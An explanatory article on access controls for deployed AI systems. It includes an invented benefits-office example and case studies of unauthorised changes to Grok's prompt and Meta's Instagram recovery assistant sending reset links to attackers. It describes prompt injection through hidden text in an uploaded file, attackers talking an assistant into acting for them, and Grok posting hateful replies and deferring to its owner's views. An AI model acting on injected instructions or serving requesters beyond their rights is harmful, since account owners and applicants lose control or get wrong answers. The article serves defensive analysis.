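# Administrative access restrictions on deployed AI systems, and why control over insiders can fail to contain them

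## Who can change a deployed AI system, and how access rules decide it

Administrative access restrictions are rules about who may use a computer system and who may change how it behaves. Banks, hospitals and government offices have relied on them for decades. Organisations now apply the same restrictions to AI systems, such as the chatbot on a council website or the assistant that drafts decisions on benefit claims. They usually assign roles, keep a short list of approved people, require a second person to approve risky changes, and keep a log.

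An administrator is a person who may change how the system behaves or decide who may use it. Everyone else who works with the system is a user, such as a resident who asks the council chatbot a question. An administrator can rewrite the chatbot's system prompt, the standing instructions that the language model receives before any user speaks to it, and so alter the answers every resident gets. The administrator may also be able to loosen the content filters, connect the chatbot to a new database, open and close accounts, or read other people's conversations. These permissions are called privileged access. The catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST SP 800-53) classes administrators under privileged roles, whose holders may perform security functions that ordinary users may not.

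Limiting the number of administrators protects a system only to the extent that no one else can change it. With AI systems, other people often can.

### Roles, permissions and sessions

The standard scheme is role-based access control (RBAC), in which the organisation attaches permissions to roles and people get permissions only through the roles they hold. Ferraiolo and Kuhn proposed it in *Role-Based Access Controls* (1992) as a better fit for companies and civilian agencies than discretionary access control, an older scheme in which anyone with access to a file may pass that access on to others. They objected that in most organisations the employer, not the staff, owns the information staff work with. A hospital can permit doctors to prescribe, for example, but a doctor should not be able to pass that permission on to a nurse.

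Their version has three rules:

1. A person can carry out a transaction only while that person has an active role.
2. The active role must be one that the organisation has authorised for that person.
3. The transaction must be among those attached to the active role.

A "transaction" here means an operation tied to particular data. Ferraiolo and Kuhn give the example of a bank teller and an accounting supervisor who need exactly the same read and write access to the same files. They differ in the procedure each may run, since the teller records deposits and the supervisor makes corrections. Similarly, in an AI system, permission to overwrite the file that holds a system prompt is much broader than permission to run a "propose a prompt change" procedure that saves the old text, records the author and waits for approval.

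All three rules set conditions that a request must meet, but meeting them does not guarantee access, because an organisation can add others. For example, a trainee supervisor might hold the supervisor role with some of its transactions switched off.

Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, gave the scheme the mathematical form that most later work builds on. Their base model has these parts:

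- a set of users U, a set of roles R and a set of permissions P;
- a relation UA of (user, role) pairs, which records who holds which role;
- a relation PA of (permission, role) pairs, which records what each role carries;
- a set of sessions S. Each session belongs to one user from start to finish, and in it the user switches on some or all of the roles that UA gives them.

A session s has every permission assigned to at least one of its active roles, which is the set { p : (p, r) ∈ PA for some role r active in s }. The system refuses any request that needs a permission outside that set.

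Suppose an employee, Ana, holds two roles, caseworker and prompt editor, and logs in with only the caseworker role active. If she tries to edit the system prompt, the system blocks the edit until she activates the prompt editor role. She makes the change and switches the role off again. If someone hijacks her session while only the caseworker role is active, the hijacker gets only a caseworker's permissions. In the base model, Ana decides when to activate a role. Microsoft's *Configure Privileged Roles to Manage AI*, a guide for companies that use its AI products, recommends a stricter arrangement in which administrators are only eligible for a powerful role and must request it each time, for a limited period, with approval and logging.

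Someone also has to maintain UA and PA. Sandhu and colleagues call the permissions to change these relations administrative permissions and keep them separate from ordinary ones, so a security officer could grant access to records without being able to read them. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) explained in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that to find out whether a user named O'Hara could get at a file, one must check whether O'Hara has access to it, then whether O'Hara can change who has access, then whether O'Hara can change who may change that, and so on. Restricting edits of a chatbot's instructions to three people is therefore only as effective as the controls on who can add a fourth.

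According to NIST, a US standards committee adopted a version of role-based access control (RBAC) as an industry standard in 2004. Guidance for AI systems has adopted it largely unchanged. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), a government guidance document, advises operators to apply RBAC, distinguish users from administrators, and require stronger login and dedicated workstations for administrative work.

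### Least privilege, separation of duties, lists and logs

RBAC is only a mechanism, and Sandhu and colleagues point out that a security officer could configure it in ways that violate the principles it is supposed to support. The first of these is least privilege. In Saltzer and Schroeder's wording, "every program and every user" should work with the smallest set of privileges that the job needs. That includes AI assistants, which are programs and often have their own logins and permissions. According to STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, a copy of NIST's current catalogue, least privilege applies to users "or processes acting on behalf of users".

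In practice, AI systems tend to push organisations to grant more access than people need. Microsoft observes that AI brings management tasks that do not match existing IT jobs, and that organisations without a plan for these tasks fall back on the Global Administrator role, which can do nearly everything. NIST warns of a similar problem in role-based access control (RBAC), where a role with more permissions than its holders need gives the excess to all of them.

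Separation of duties means that no one person may carry out a sensitive action alone. The usual example is a payment, which one person initiates and another authorises. Ferraiolo and Kuhn distinguish a static version, in which nobody who can initiate payments can ever authorise them, from a dynamic one, in which the same person may do both, but never for the same payment. The dynamic version is more flexible but harder to enforce, because the system has to check the person's identity as well as their active role. For a system prompt, the dynamic version would let anyone on a small team write or approve changes, so long as nobody approves their own.

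Saltzer and Schroeder compared requiring two people's approval to a safe-deposit box with two keys held by different people, which no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open. The two people can still conspire, so NIST suggests that organisations consider rotating the pairs. It also tells them to weigh the risk of requiring two approvals when safety depends on an immediate response. If a chatbot starts giving dangerous advice at night, for example, its operator might reasonably want one person to be able to switch it off.

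The approved list also has a formal counterpart, which Sandhu and colleagues call a cardinality constraint. It caps how many members a role may have. They note two ways the cap can fail. If one person has two user accounts, the system counts them as two people. And if two permissions allow the same operation, capping the holders of one doesn't limit the holders of the other. Most of the trouble with such caps in AI systems comes from the second weakness.

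In a role hierarchy, a senior role can inherit the permissions of the junior roles beneath it. Someone who counts only the people assigned directly to "prompt editor" may miss a department head who inherits that role's permissions.

Audit logs record who did what and when, but they do not stop anyone. Saltzer and Schroeder compared the approach to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, where a thief can get in but the damage will show. They doubted it would work on computers, since a clever attacker can undo the damage and alter the record. It therefore matters a great deal who controls the log. NIST's text on separation of duties, in STIG Viewer's copy, says that the staff who administer access should not also administer audit. NIST also tells organisations to review accounts regularly. These access reviews check whether everyone who holds a permission still needs it. Shared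 accounts weaken both the log and the review, because an entry under a shared name does not show who acted.

### The control points of an AI system

Access rules govern requests to change particular parts of a system, and which parts matter depends on the system. A control point here means any part of a deployed AI system that, if changed, alters what the system says or does. Harvard's *Best Practices* for managing generative AI, written for the university's departments, covers data sources, memory, connected tools, credentials, logs and vendors as well as model choice and prompt configuration. The table lists the main control points of a typical assistant that one organisation buys from another. The last column describes the common case, but contracts and products differ.

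| Control point | What a change to it does | Who can normally write to it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Can shift every answer while the instructions stay the same | The supplier; sometimes the operator picks the version or the date |
| System prompt | Changes the assistant's standing instructions | The operator's administrators and developers |
| Safety settings | Change what the assistant refuses, filters or flags | The operator's administrators, within limits that the supplier sets |
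| Reference documents and memory | Change the facts and text on which answers draw | Anyone who can edit or upload a source; for memory, often the users themselves |
| Tools and their credentials | Change what the assistant can look up, send or alter | Administrators who connect tools, and the owners of the connected systems |
| User accounts | Change who may use or administer the assistant | Account administrators and the staff who run the login system |
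| Monitoring | Changes what anyone can find out afterwards | Security staff, and the supplier where it keeps the logs |

The supplier is the company that builds or hosts the system, and the operator is the organisation that runs it for its own purposes. A company that offers its own model to the public is both, so its staff can write to every row.

No single administrator role covers everything in the table. Microsoft's guide divides the work among more than a dozen roles. The AI Administrator manages the settings of Copilot, the company's assistant, and approves agents, which are AI systems that can act through tools. The SharePoint Administrator controls the sharing settings that determine which documents Copilot can draw on, and the Application Administrator handles consent for AI applications to use other services. On Microsoft's security dashboard, the AI Administrator cannot see the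 organisation's inventory of AI models or the servers that connect agents to outside systems. A company that restricts only the AI Administrator role therefore leaves part of the table unrestricted.

The row for documents differs most from older software. A payroll program processes an uploaded text file the same way whatever the text says, but a language model's answer depends on the text it reads. If someone edits the document that states the filing deadline, the assistant will state a different deadline, just as if they had changed the system prompt. Text in a document can also work as an instruction to the model, an attack known as prompt injection. Sandhu and colleagues' warning about two permissions for one operation applies here, because permission to edit the prompt and permission to edit a document both let a person change what the assistant tells people, and the organisation has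 capped only one of them.

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation, which requires a system to check every access to every object, does not prevent the clerk's edit. The shared drive checks whether the clerk has the right to edit the document, and the clerk does. The chatbot's own access rules never apply, because nobody has requested administrative access to the chatbot.

*Deploying AI Systems Securely* advises operators to fully evaluate the accuracy, performance and security of each new model version before returning the system to service. This advice is sound for operators who control the timing of updates, but an operator whose supplier updates the model on its own schedule may learn of the change from its users. NIST has begun to adapt its SP 800-53 catalogue of security controls to AI, including language-model assistants and agents, but the resulting control overlays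 were still in development in October 2026.

### The confused deputy

Tools and credentials raise a problem that computer scientists knew about long before language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that turns code into something the machine can run, in a system directory. Staff wanted the compiler to save usage statistics there, so they gave it permission to write files in that directory, which also held the company's billing records.

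The compiler also let its users name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave it the name of the billing file. The operating system checked whether the compiler was allowed to write to that file, found that it was, and let it overwrite the billing records.

The user did not need permission to write to the billing file, because the compiler had it. Hardy concluded that the compiler "serves two masters", because it carries authority both from its own licence and from whoever runs it, and that it had no way to specify which one it was using for a given request. A confused deputy is a program like this one, which has more permissions than the person making a request and uses them on that person's behalf without checking their right to make it.

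Hardy found problems with the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write to the system directory, but some users might have a legitimate reason to send output there. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but then someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Tymshare did add a way for a program to declare whose authority it was using, but soon found that some programs needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and grant the right to write to it. The user hands the program a token for the output file, so a user with no right to the billing file has no token for it to hand over.

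An AI assistant with its own login is in the same position as that compiler whenever it acts for people who have fewer permissions than it does. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that every agent acting for a chain of people and programs is a potential confused deputy, and that existing access rules are poorly suited to detecting this. They check one request from one party at a time, and usually identify only the most recent caller, not whoever made the original request. They can also allow a series of individually permitted steps that together amount to a leak. Tallam's diagnosis does not depend on the proposed remedy, a design with a small reference implementation that has not yet been evaluated as a full system against live agents.

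### An invented example: the benefits office

In this invented example, an office uses an AI assistant, built and hosted by a supplier, to answer applicants' questions, summarise the documents they upload and draft decisions for caseworkers. Forty people can administer the assistant, many because they once helped to install it. After an internal review, the office cuts the number of administrators to three, requires them to use a stronger login and logs every administrative change.

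The office cut the number of people with administrative access from forty to three. Administrators control the system prompt, the policy settings (the office's name for its safety settings), user roles and the logs, so any of them could tell the assistant to discourage appeals, switch off a filter, give a friend an account or tamper with the record. After the cut, there are thirty-seven fewer passwords that would give an attacker this access, and when a setting changes unexpectedly there are only three people to ask. These are real gains, but three people are few for separating duties, and if the same three also manage the logs, the office has broken NIST's rule about keeping access and audit separate. Someone outside the group should hold the logs.

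Four other routes remain just as they were.

The supplier updates the model one night, without any action by the office. The system prompt is the same, but the new version is stricter about incomplete forms and drafts more refusals.

Applicants upload documents for the assistant to read. One applicant's bank statement contains a line of white text on a white background telling the assistant that staff have already verified the applicant's income. Whether the assistant acts on this claim depends on the model and any other defences, not on how many people have administrator access.

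The assistant takes its answers from a knowledge base, a shared set of pages on rules and deadlines that two hundred caseworkers can edit. One of them updates a page and types 14 days where the regulation sets 40. The assistant then gives the wrong deadline to everyone who asks.

Finally, the assistant has a service account, a login that belongs to a program, and this account can read every case file in the region. A caseworker who may open only one district's files asks the assistant to summarise a neighbour's claim from another district. The file system checks the assistant's permission rather than the caseworker's, so the assistant produces the summary. Hardy's compiler failed in the same way with the billing records.

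The cut from forty administrators to three was a reduction of more than 92 per cent. If none of the forty was also a caseworker, the number of employees who could change what the assistant told applicants fell by only about 15 per cent, from 240 to 203. If some of the thirty-seven who lost administrative access were caseworkers, the second reduction is smaller still. Head counts are a crude measure, since a caseworker who edits one page has far less influence than someone who can rewrite the whole prompt, but one page was enough to cause the deadline error.

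This office would pass an access review, which would find three administrators, each approved and with a current need for access, and no unauthorised changes in the log.

Each case in the following sections therefore raises two separate questions. The first is whether the restriction held, meaning that only approved people used the administrative permissions, and only as the organisation had agreed. The second is whether the system stayed under its operator's control, meaning that it kept doing what the operator had decided, for the people the operator meant it to serve. In the benefits office, the restriction held but the system did not stay under the operator's control. The reverse can also happen. If a former administrator logs in through an account nobody closed, looks around and changes nothing, the restriction has failed but the assistant still behaves as the office intended.

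The two answers also rest on different evidence. A complete log of administrative actions can usually settle whether the restriction held. To judge whether the operator kept control, someone needs to know which model version was running, which documents the assistant had read and what its service account did, and compare this with a written record of what the operator had decided.

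## Grok in 2025, when staff changed a public chatbot's instructions without approval

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, builds the chatbot Grok and also runs it for the public, on its own website and on the social network X, where Grok replies to people's posts. xAI is therefore both supplier and operator, and its staff can reach every control point, from the model to the monitoring. Three times in 2025 Grok's instructions changed in ways that the company later disowned. xAI attributed the February and May changes to people acting without approval. It attributed the July change to a code update and did not accuse anyone of breaking a rule.

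### February: one employee edits the prompt

Within about a week of Grok 3's release, an X user known as Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of its system prompt. VentureBeat reported that the screenshots showed an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Walls could find it because xAI deliberately left its prompts unprotected. A chatbot's output about its own instructions can be wrong, but xAI confirmed this one.

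*xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports the company's account, given by cofounder Igor Babuschkin. He said that an employee who had joined from OpenAI added the line to Grok's prompt without asking anyone for confirmation, thinking it would help. According to Babuschkin, xAI removed the line as soon as users pointed it out, and Musk was not involved. He also said that the system was working as it should and that he was glad xAI kept its prompts open.

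The openness let outsiders find the line, and xAI then removed it, but nothing inside the company had stopped it from going live. Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, asked on X whether people could really change Grok's prompt without review. xAI did not make clear whether it had no review at the time or had one that this employee could ignore. Either way, one person could both write and release the change, which separation of duties is meant to prevent. Babuschkin did not say when the employee made the edit, but it cannot have been live in Grok 3 for much more than a week.

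### May: a change that got round the review

On 14 May 2025 Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to people who had asked about something else. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that it did so when users asked about a baseball player's salary, a wrestling match and how often HBO had renamed its streaming service. CNBC reproduced the behaviour. Users noticed it the same day, without seeing the prompt, because the replies were obviously off topic. A subtler instruction that biased only answers to questions about South Africa could have lasted much longer.

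xAI posted its explanation on Thursday 15 May, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). VentureBeat printed the full text. At about 3:15 in the morning, Pacific time, someone had made an unauthorised modification to the prompt of the Grok bot on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said that this person had circumvented its existing code review process for prompt changes. In code review, a second engineer reads a proposed change before it goes live.

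Everything known about what happened inside xAI comes from the company's statement. Outsiders established that the replies existed and appeared in unrelated conversations, but not who made the change, how that person got past the review, or what the added text said. xAI gave a start time but no end time, and it never named the person responsible. Musk had amplified similar claims about South Africa before, which fed speculation on X, but no evidence links him to the edit. Grok also generated replies blaming a "rogue employee", but these are not evidence, since a language model can produce a plausible story about its maker without access to the facts.

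The restriction failed more seriously in May than in February. This time xAI said that it had a rule requiring review and that someone with enough access to change the live prompt had bypassed it. If the deployment system had rejected any prompt without a recorded approval, that person would also have had to break or alter the system to skip the review.

### July: sixteen hours of old instructions

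Over the 4 July weekend, xAI changed Grok's published instructions. Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, that the new text told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler".

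xAI did not blame the published line. Its explanation, quoted at length in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), was that an update to an upstream code path, at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, had brought a set of deprecated instructions back into use. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

A code update can change a model's prompt because the text the model receives is often not a single file. xAI's published prompts are templates with gaps that a program fills for each request. The program selects which instructions to include and adds the user's post and other context. If it starts adding an old block of text, the model gets a different system prompt even though nobody has edited the current one. Anyone who could change that code could therefore have caused the July failure. xAI did not describe this group, which may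 differ from the people who edit prompts.

xAI said it found the harmful lines by ablation, which means removing parts of the instructions and checking whether the behaviour changes. One line told Grok it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and a third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these lines made Grok put engagement ahead of its core values and reinforce whatever views users had already brought to a thread, including hate speech.

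The update thus gave X users some control over Grok that xAI had not meant to give them. Anyone could set the tone of a thread by posting in it, and Grok would match that tone. Musk said Grok was too compliant with user prompts. That cannot fully explain the problem, because Engadget reported that some of the Nazi references came without any such prompting.

The published line about political incorrectness may also have contributed. The timing supports xAI's explanation, since that line was added before the 7 July update and the worst posts came after the update. But the published line and one of the old ones encouraged similar behaviour, and outsiders have to rely on xAI's account of what its tests showed.

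xAI had promised in May to publish its prompts. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the software developer Simon Willison found that the instruction xAI blamed, a line about offending people, appeared nowhere in the history of the prompts it had published.

### Testing xAI's three remedies

After the May incident, xAI announced three measures. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change. It would add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review. It would also set up a 24-hour team to catch bad answers that its automated systems missed. The table compares these measures with four ways Grok's behaviour can change.

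| Change | Published prompts | Review that staff cannot skip | Round-the-clock monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee edits the prompt alone | Reveal it, if publication is automatic | Stops it | Catches it once replies look wrong |
| A code update brings in other instructions | Reveal it only if the published text is what the model receives | Stops it only if the reviewer traces what the code loads | Catches it once replies look wrong |
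| Management approves a slanted instruction | Reveal it | Does not stop it | No help if staff treat the replies as intended |
| The model behaves differently under the same prompt | Do not reveal it | Does not apply, as the prompt is unchanged | Catches it if the change is obvious |

Publishing prompts could guard against companies as well as rogue employees. The AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* warns that as people get more of their information, and perhaps their opinions, from AI, a company could steer them in ways that are hard to pin down. It imagines a future Grok guiding users towards pro-Musk views, and argues that publishing the full prompt and the specification, a document setting out how the developer intends its model to behave, would keep companies from trying this.

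Something close to the imagined case happened in July 2025, apparently without any instruction. In a post quoted by Fortune (2025), xAI explained that when users asked Grok 4 "What do you think?", it reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said on the subject. The Decoder reported Willison's view that the model probably did this because it knew who made it and who owned the company. If so, someone reading the prompt would have found no instruction to do it. The fix, however, was public. Willison (2025) linked to the edit in which xAI told Grok to base its responses on independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

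xAI copied its prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison recommended that the repository update automatically whenever a new prompt went live. xAI had promised to publish its prompts after an insider evaded review, and someone who does that is unlikely to copy the edit to a public page. With automatic publication, the edit would appear there even if the insider didn't want it to, unless they could also disable the publishing step.

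xAI did not keep the repository current. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a nonprofit's comparison of nine AI companies, gives December 2025 as the date of its last update. It lists prompts for Grok 4 and Grok 3 among the contents, but none for Grok 4.3, a version whose safety test results were already available by the end of May 2026. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts* listing, on an index of software projects, likewise showed no changes for six months. The prompts may have stayed the same while the models changed, but outsiders cannot tell an unchanged prompt from an unpublished one.

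This is still relatively open by industry standards. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published no system prompts for their deployed models. Anthropic publishes the prompts for its Claude website and mobile apps and logs changes to them, but it leaves out the descriptions of Claude's tools and the prompts for customers who use the model through its API.

xAI turned to publication again in July 2026, when users discovered that its command-line coding tool could upload the whole directory in which they ran it. One person reported losing control of SSH keys (login credentials for other computers) and a password database this way. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, noted that xAI disabled the feature and released the tool's code within hours. Musk promised to delete the uploaded data, but Willison had seen no official explanation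 of why the tool collected it.

xAI did not say how it would prevent staff from skipping review, and in July it did not say whether anyone had reviewed the code update. A reviewer would have seen the changed lines of code, but not necessarily the old instructions those lines would load. A better check would compare the full text the model was about to receive with the last approved version.

xAI's own safety policy gives little further detail. In its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* of 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) names insiders among the threats it guards against, and promises role-based access, least privilege and regular reviews of access. But it ties these measures to protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), personal data and users' content. The sections on safeguards and security contain no commitment to have a second person approve prompt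 changes or to publish the prompts. The same document lists system prompts as one of the safeguards that make Grok refuse harmful requests, so anyone who can edit the prompt unreviewed can also weaken that safeguard.

The July incident tested xAI's new monitoring team within two months. xAI said it noticed the undesired responses on the morning of 8 July and began investigating at once. The incident had started at 11 pm the night before and lasted 16 hours, until about 3 pm, so Grok kept posting for at least three hours after xAI had noticed. Stopping the bot before looking for the cause would have caused little extra disruption, since xAI paused the replies that day anyway.

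xAI still relies partly on outsiders to notice incidents. Its 2026 framework lists public comments on X among the ways it learns of them, which is how the February instruction came to light. xAI also pays people who report flaws, but according to the Future of Life Institute, that programme covers ordinary security holes and explicitly excludes model behaviour.

### Approval from the top, and the June 2026 lawsuit

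None of these remedies restrains the people who decide what the prompt should contain. The line that xAI published over the 4 July weekend is the clearest example. Outsiders could read it and object, but no evidence suggests that anyone bypassed a check to add it. An auditor who compared the prompt with the record of approved changes would presumably have found that they matched.

In June 2026 a former xAI engineer, Devin Kim, sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, for retaliation and wrongful discharge. Kim joined in 2024 and rose to a leadership position within months. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a Reuters report, describes Kim's claim that Musk expected proper safety testing, but that the cofounder Jimmy Ba, Kim's supervisor, defied those directions and rejected safety mechanisms. Ba allegedly fired Kim in September 2025,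 just before a planned presentation on safety to the company's leaders.

According to Mint's *Former xAI engineer claims he was fired for raising safety concerns*, Kim's complaint also alleges that Ba tried to avoid legally required testing of the Grok Code 1 model in the European Union by misrepresenting aspects of it, and that Musk eventually had to intervene. Kim says he worked to re-evaluate Grok's political bias after the July posts.

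These are one party's claims in a dispute over a dismissal. Reuters said that neither xAI nor SpaceX immediately responded to requests for comment, and Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?* reported no formal comment from either. The reported allegations concern safety testing before release, not who changed the prompt in February or May. If they are true, a manager could set aside a check that the company's owner wanted, and in at least one case the check stayed in place only because the owner stepped in. Requiring a second person's approval offers little protection when that person reports to the one asking for it.

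Staff who see unapproved changes need somewhere to report them. The Future of Life Institute found no public whistleblowing policy at xAI and scored its whistleblowing arrangements at 1.0 out of 10, against 5.7 for Anthropic and 5.4 for OpenAI. In an earlier survey, xAI had described some internal protections, including confidentiality and a ban on retaliation. The score is based partly on those answers, but the Institute gives no points where a company supplied no information, so the score may understate what xAI's employees can do in practice.

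## Meta's account recovery assistant in 2026, when outsiders used the AI's own permissions

In the Grok incidents, the people who changed the chatbot's behaviour worked for the company that ran it. In June 2026, Meta disclosed a breach in which no insider appears to have played a part. Outsiders took over Instagram accounts through a support tool that had permission to help people reset their passwords.

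### What the assistant was for

Instagram had a poor reputation for helping people who were locked out of their accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) quoted a security blog's complaint that recovering a valuable account could take weeks of back-and-forth with an automated ticketing system. In March 2026 Meta (2026) announced the worldwide rollout of an AI support assistant that could answer questions and carry out some requests, including password resets. The company said the assistant typically responded in under five seconds. It had also begun offering the assistant to people who could not log in, starting with selected cases in the US and Canada. Meta's *Customer support* page also advertised help with regaining access to an account and changing its contact information.

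Meta calls the Instagram recovery tool High Touch Support (HTS). Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, describes HTS as an AI-assisted tool that locked-out users could ask to send a password reset link to their email address.

Whoever opens a password reset link can choose a new password, so websites normally send the link only to an address already on file. A stranger can start a reset by typing someone else's username into a "forgot password" form, but cannot choose where the link goes.

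HTS could start a reset and send the link to any address the requester supplied. Ordinary Instagram users cannot do that to another person's account, so this was privileged access. HTS could do it even though Meta intended it to send links only to addresses on file.

### What Meta reported

The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), a public register, puts the number of people affected at 20,225, including 30 in Maine. It dates the breach to 17 April 2026 and its discovery to 31 May, 44 days later. The breach may have begun earlier, because Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) cited a report that Telegram users had been discussing the weakness since March. Those discussions do not prove that anyone used the weakness before 17 April, but Meta did not explain how it arrived at that date.

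Meta discovered the attack on a weekend when hijackers were defacing well-known accounts with pro-Iranian messages. These included the Obama White House account, dormant since 2017, and the account of the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. Instructions for the attack were also spreading on Telegram. Meta did not say what alerted it, but the public damage is a likely explanation. Attackers who wanted to sell short usernames, which fetch high prices, had reason to keep quiet. Isaac and Tan (2026), in *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked*, reported from internal Meta documents that attackers took over and changed the usernames of more than 3,500 accounts.

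The attack worked only on accounts without two-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. Engadget's early report, citing security researchers, had said that accounts with two-factor login were compromised too. Meta's letter contradicts that, and so do the hackers, who said their method failed on every account with two-factor login, according to Krebs on Security.

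Meta calls its figure an upper bound. It counted people whose password had been reset through HTS, who had no two-factor login, and whose account an unauthorised person had probably entered. Some of them may have been the real owners, using the tool as intended. An owner who had lost access to an old mailbox and entered a new address would presumably have left much the same trace as a thief. Some coverage nonetheless reported the figure as a minimum. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from this week in security, gave it as "at least 20,225".

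The larger figure in Isaac and Tan's headline comes from the same internal documents, which list about 34,000 affected accounts and 20,000 breached ones. They do not explain the other 14,000. Attackers may have reset those passwords and then been stopped by two-factor login. If so, the larger number is closer to a count of how often the system sent a link it should not have sent.

An attacker who hijacked an account could have accessed its direct messages, phone number, date of birth and linked services. Meta said it did not know what information, if any, the attackers had viewed.

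### Persuasion or a missing check

The first reports described a chatbot that followed the attackers' instructions, as in 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the network company Lumen, told Krebs on Security that AI bots, like human support staff, are vulnerable to persuasion and trickery. A Reuters analysis, carried by Inside Retail as *How the Sephora Instagram hack exposed Meta’s AI weakness*, said attackers had talked the chatbot into handing over access. Aiden Sinnott of the security company Sophos called the attack a form of prompt injection, according to bzh.life's *Хакери зламали Instagram-акаунт Білого дому часів Обами через ШІ-помічника Meta*, a Ukrainian summary of a Guardian story.

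Meta rejected this. Its lawyers wrote that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in "a separate code path". Because of the bug, the system did not properly check that the address a person supplied matched the one on the account, and it sent the link when it should have rejected the request. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that some backend checks had failed but that "it wasn't due to the AI agent itself" (*Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached*).

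Outsiders had videos and screenshots of conversations with the assistant, which show what people typed and how it replied, but not what the software behind the conversation was supposed to check. Meta can see that software, but it had a motive to clear the AI because it had just introduced a customer service agent for businesses. Still, its repair plan fits its explanation. Meta promised to fix the address check before relaunching HTS, and the letter mentions no change to the model.

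The two accounts are also compatible. Whether anyone persuaded the model depends on its instructions, which Meta has not published. If they required the model to confirm that the address belonged to the account, it did not follow them, and persuasion was part of the cause. If they left that check to other software, no one needed to persuade the model to skip it. The model's task was to send reset links to people locked out of their accounts, so "prompt injection" would be a poor description of a request for one.

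The two readings call for different remedies. If the model was the safeguard and people talked their way past it, Meta could train it to be more suspicious, rewrite its instructions or add a filter for manipulative requests. Each of these would lower the success rate, but not to zero. If a hypothetical model refused 999 of every 1,000 improper requests, someone who made 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and each success would make a stranger lose their account. Testing such a model is also slow, because a tester has to try many wordings, and a clean result shows only that those wordings failed.

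On Meta's account the fault was missing authorisation, an ordinary kind of software bug in which a program carries out a request without checking that the person may make it. The cure is a fixed rule outside the model. If E(a) is the set of email addresses on file for account a, the rule is:

*send a reset link for account a to address x only if x is in E(a).*

This rule does not depend on anything the requester says. Even if a false story led the model to pass the request along, the software would still not send the link. A test that requested a reset using an address that did not belong to the account would have exposed the gap.

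The rule must also use the addresses in E(a) as they stood before the conversation began. Press accounts describe the assistant adding a new address to the account, while Meta's letter describes a link going to an address that was never associated with it. If the assistant could also edit the contact details on file, it could add the stranger's address to E(a) first, and the check would pass. Sandhu and colleagues' warning about two permissions that lead to the same operation applies here, since "change the contact details" and "choose where the link goes" can both give a stranger control of an account.

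Fixed rules also have a weakness, because a missing or wrong rule affects everybody. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) contrasts a support worker who wrongly approves one request with software that repeats the same mistake around the clock. A model trained to be wary would have been a useful second barrier, but Meta said HTS was working as intended while the links went out, so stopping them cannot have been part of its intended behaviour.

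The strict rule also makes recovery harder for honest users who have lost both their account and their old mailbox, and who are among those who most need help. They would have to prove ownership some other way, perhaps from a device they had used before or through a member of staff. But 404 Media reported that people whose accounts had been stolen could find no way to reach a human. Meta credits its automated support agents with a 30 per cent rise in the number of US and Canadian users who recovered hacked accounts in 2025. A company that adopted the strict rule without providing a slower alternative would lose some of that gain.

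### The software held the privilege

HTS was a confused deputy, like the compiler in Hardy's story. The Tymshare user gave the compiler the name of the billing file, and the Instagram requester gave HTS an email address. In both cases, the software carried out the request using a permission that the person lacked.

The comparison helps to explain where the protection went missing, in four steps:

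1. HTS had to be able to act on accounts whose owners were not logged in, because helping them was its purpose.
2. A logged-out person has no permissions for the system to look up. Anyone can type a username, so typing one proves nothing.
3. The proof of ownership was therefore the mailbox. When a link goes only to the address on file, the only person who can use it is someone who can open that mailbox. The link works like Hardy's preferred remedy, a token that carries the right to act.
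4. Once the requester could name a different mailbox, that proof was gone, and the permission held by HTS served whoever was asking.

As far as anyone has reported, the restriction on administrators held while thousands of people lost control of their accounts. No outsider became an administrator, and nobody needed to steal a staff password, add a name to a list or change a setting. A review of HTS's administrators would have found approved people with a current need for access, and the log of administrative changes would have contained nothing unusual.

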